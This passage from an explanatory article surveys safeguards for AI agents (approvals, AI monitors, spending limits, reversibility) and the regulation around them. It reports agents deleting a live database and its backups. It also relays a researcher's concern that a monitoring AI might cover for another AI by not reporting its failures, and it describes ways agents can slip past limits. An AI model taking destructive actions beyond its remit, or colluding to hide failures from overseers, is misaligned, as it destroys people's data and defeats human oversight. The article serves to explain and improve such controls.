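Another remedy is to require a person's approval, but people who click "approve" all day stop reading what they approve, so it makes sense to ask only about irreversible actions. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, of which eight are irreversible, the same proportion as in Anthropic's sample. Reviewing every action for five seconds would take about 83 minutes, and few people would stay attentive throughout. Reviewing only the eight irreversible ones for half a minute each would take four minutes.

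It is hard to tell which eight they are. Claude Opus 5 thought the live database it was deleting was a test database, and deleting a test database is routine. If the agent decides what needs approval, it won't ask about the actions it has misunderstood. The approval requirement should be built into the live database, so that it applies even when the agent thinks it is working on a test one.

Companies increasingly have another AI system do the checking. Google used its million tasks to develop a live monitor that should catch unintended actions by its Gemini Spark agent, such as deleting data. A monitor is much faster than a person and doesn't get bored. However, Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Axios that the arrangement fails if the monitor protects the other AI system by not reporting its failures. The monitor may also miss the same harms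 as the agent, because it too has to recognise them.

Spending limits are simpler, because a computer can enforce them without understanding what the agent is doing. An agent with a $500 budget can't waste $50,000, however badly its goal is written. The limit has to cover total spending, or the agent can make many small purchases instead of one large one. A limit also blocks expensive work that is worth doing. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers use as much as $23,000 of coding-agent time in a day, and a cautious limit would interrupt their work.

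The last common safeguard is to make actions reversible, for instance by keeping deleted files for a month or saving a copy before each change. This takes extra storage and adds some delay, but it lets an agent work without a person approving each step. It fails if the agent can also delete the saved copies, as happened at PocketOS, where the same agent deleted the backups. Some actions also can't be undone, such as sending a message, making a payment that the recipient then spends, or firing a weapon.

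### Who has to use them

Regulators already require such limits in some industries. After the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have contributed to a sudden fall in share prices, US regulators introduced new automatic pauses in trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission also adopted a rule that year requiring brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders above preset credit or capital limits. Knight Capital's losses came two years later, and the Commission found that the firm didn't have the controls the rule required.

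The European Union's AI Act is broader. It requires that people be able to oversee, intervene in and stop "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. But an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). An agent that maintains a startup's database or a television company's files would usually fall outside the high-risk categories anyway.

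Anthropic's researchers advise governments not to require a person's approval for every action, because this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the evidence that people approve actions without paying attention supports it. The researchers prefer rules about whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene. A regulator would have to decide what counts as effective when an agent can delete a company's records in nine seconds. For most agents, the customer still makes that decision and also chooses whether to turn approvals off.
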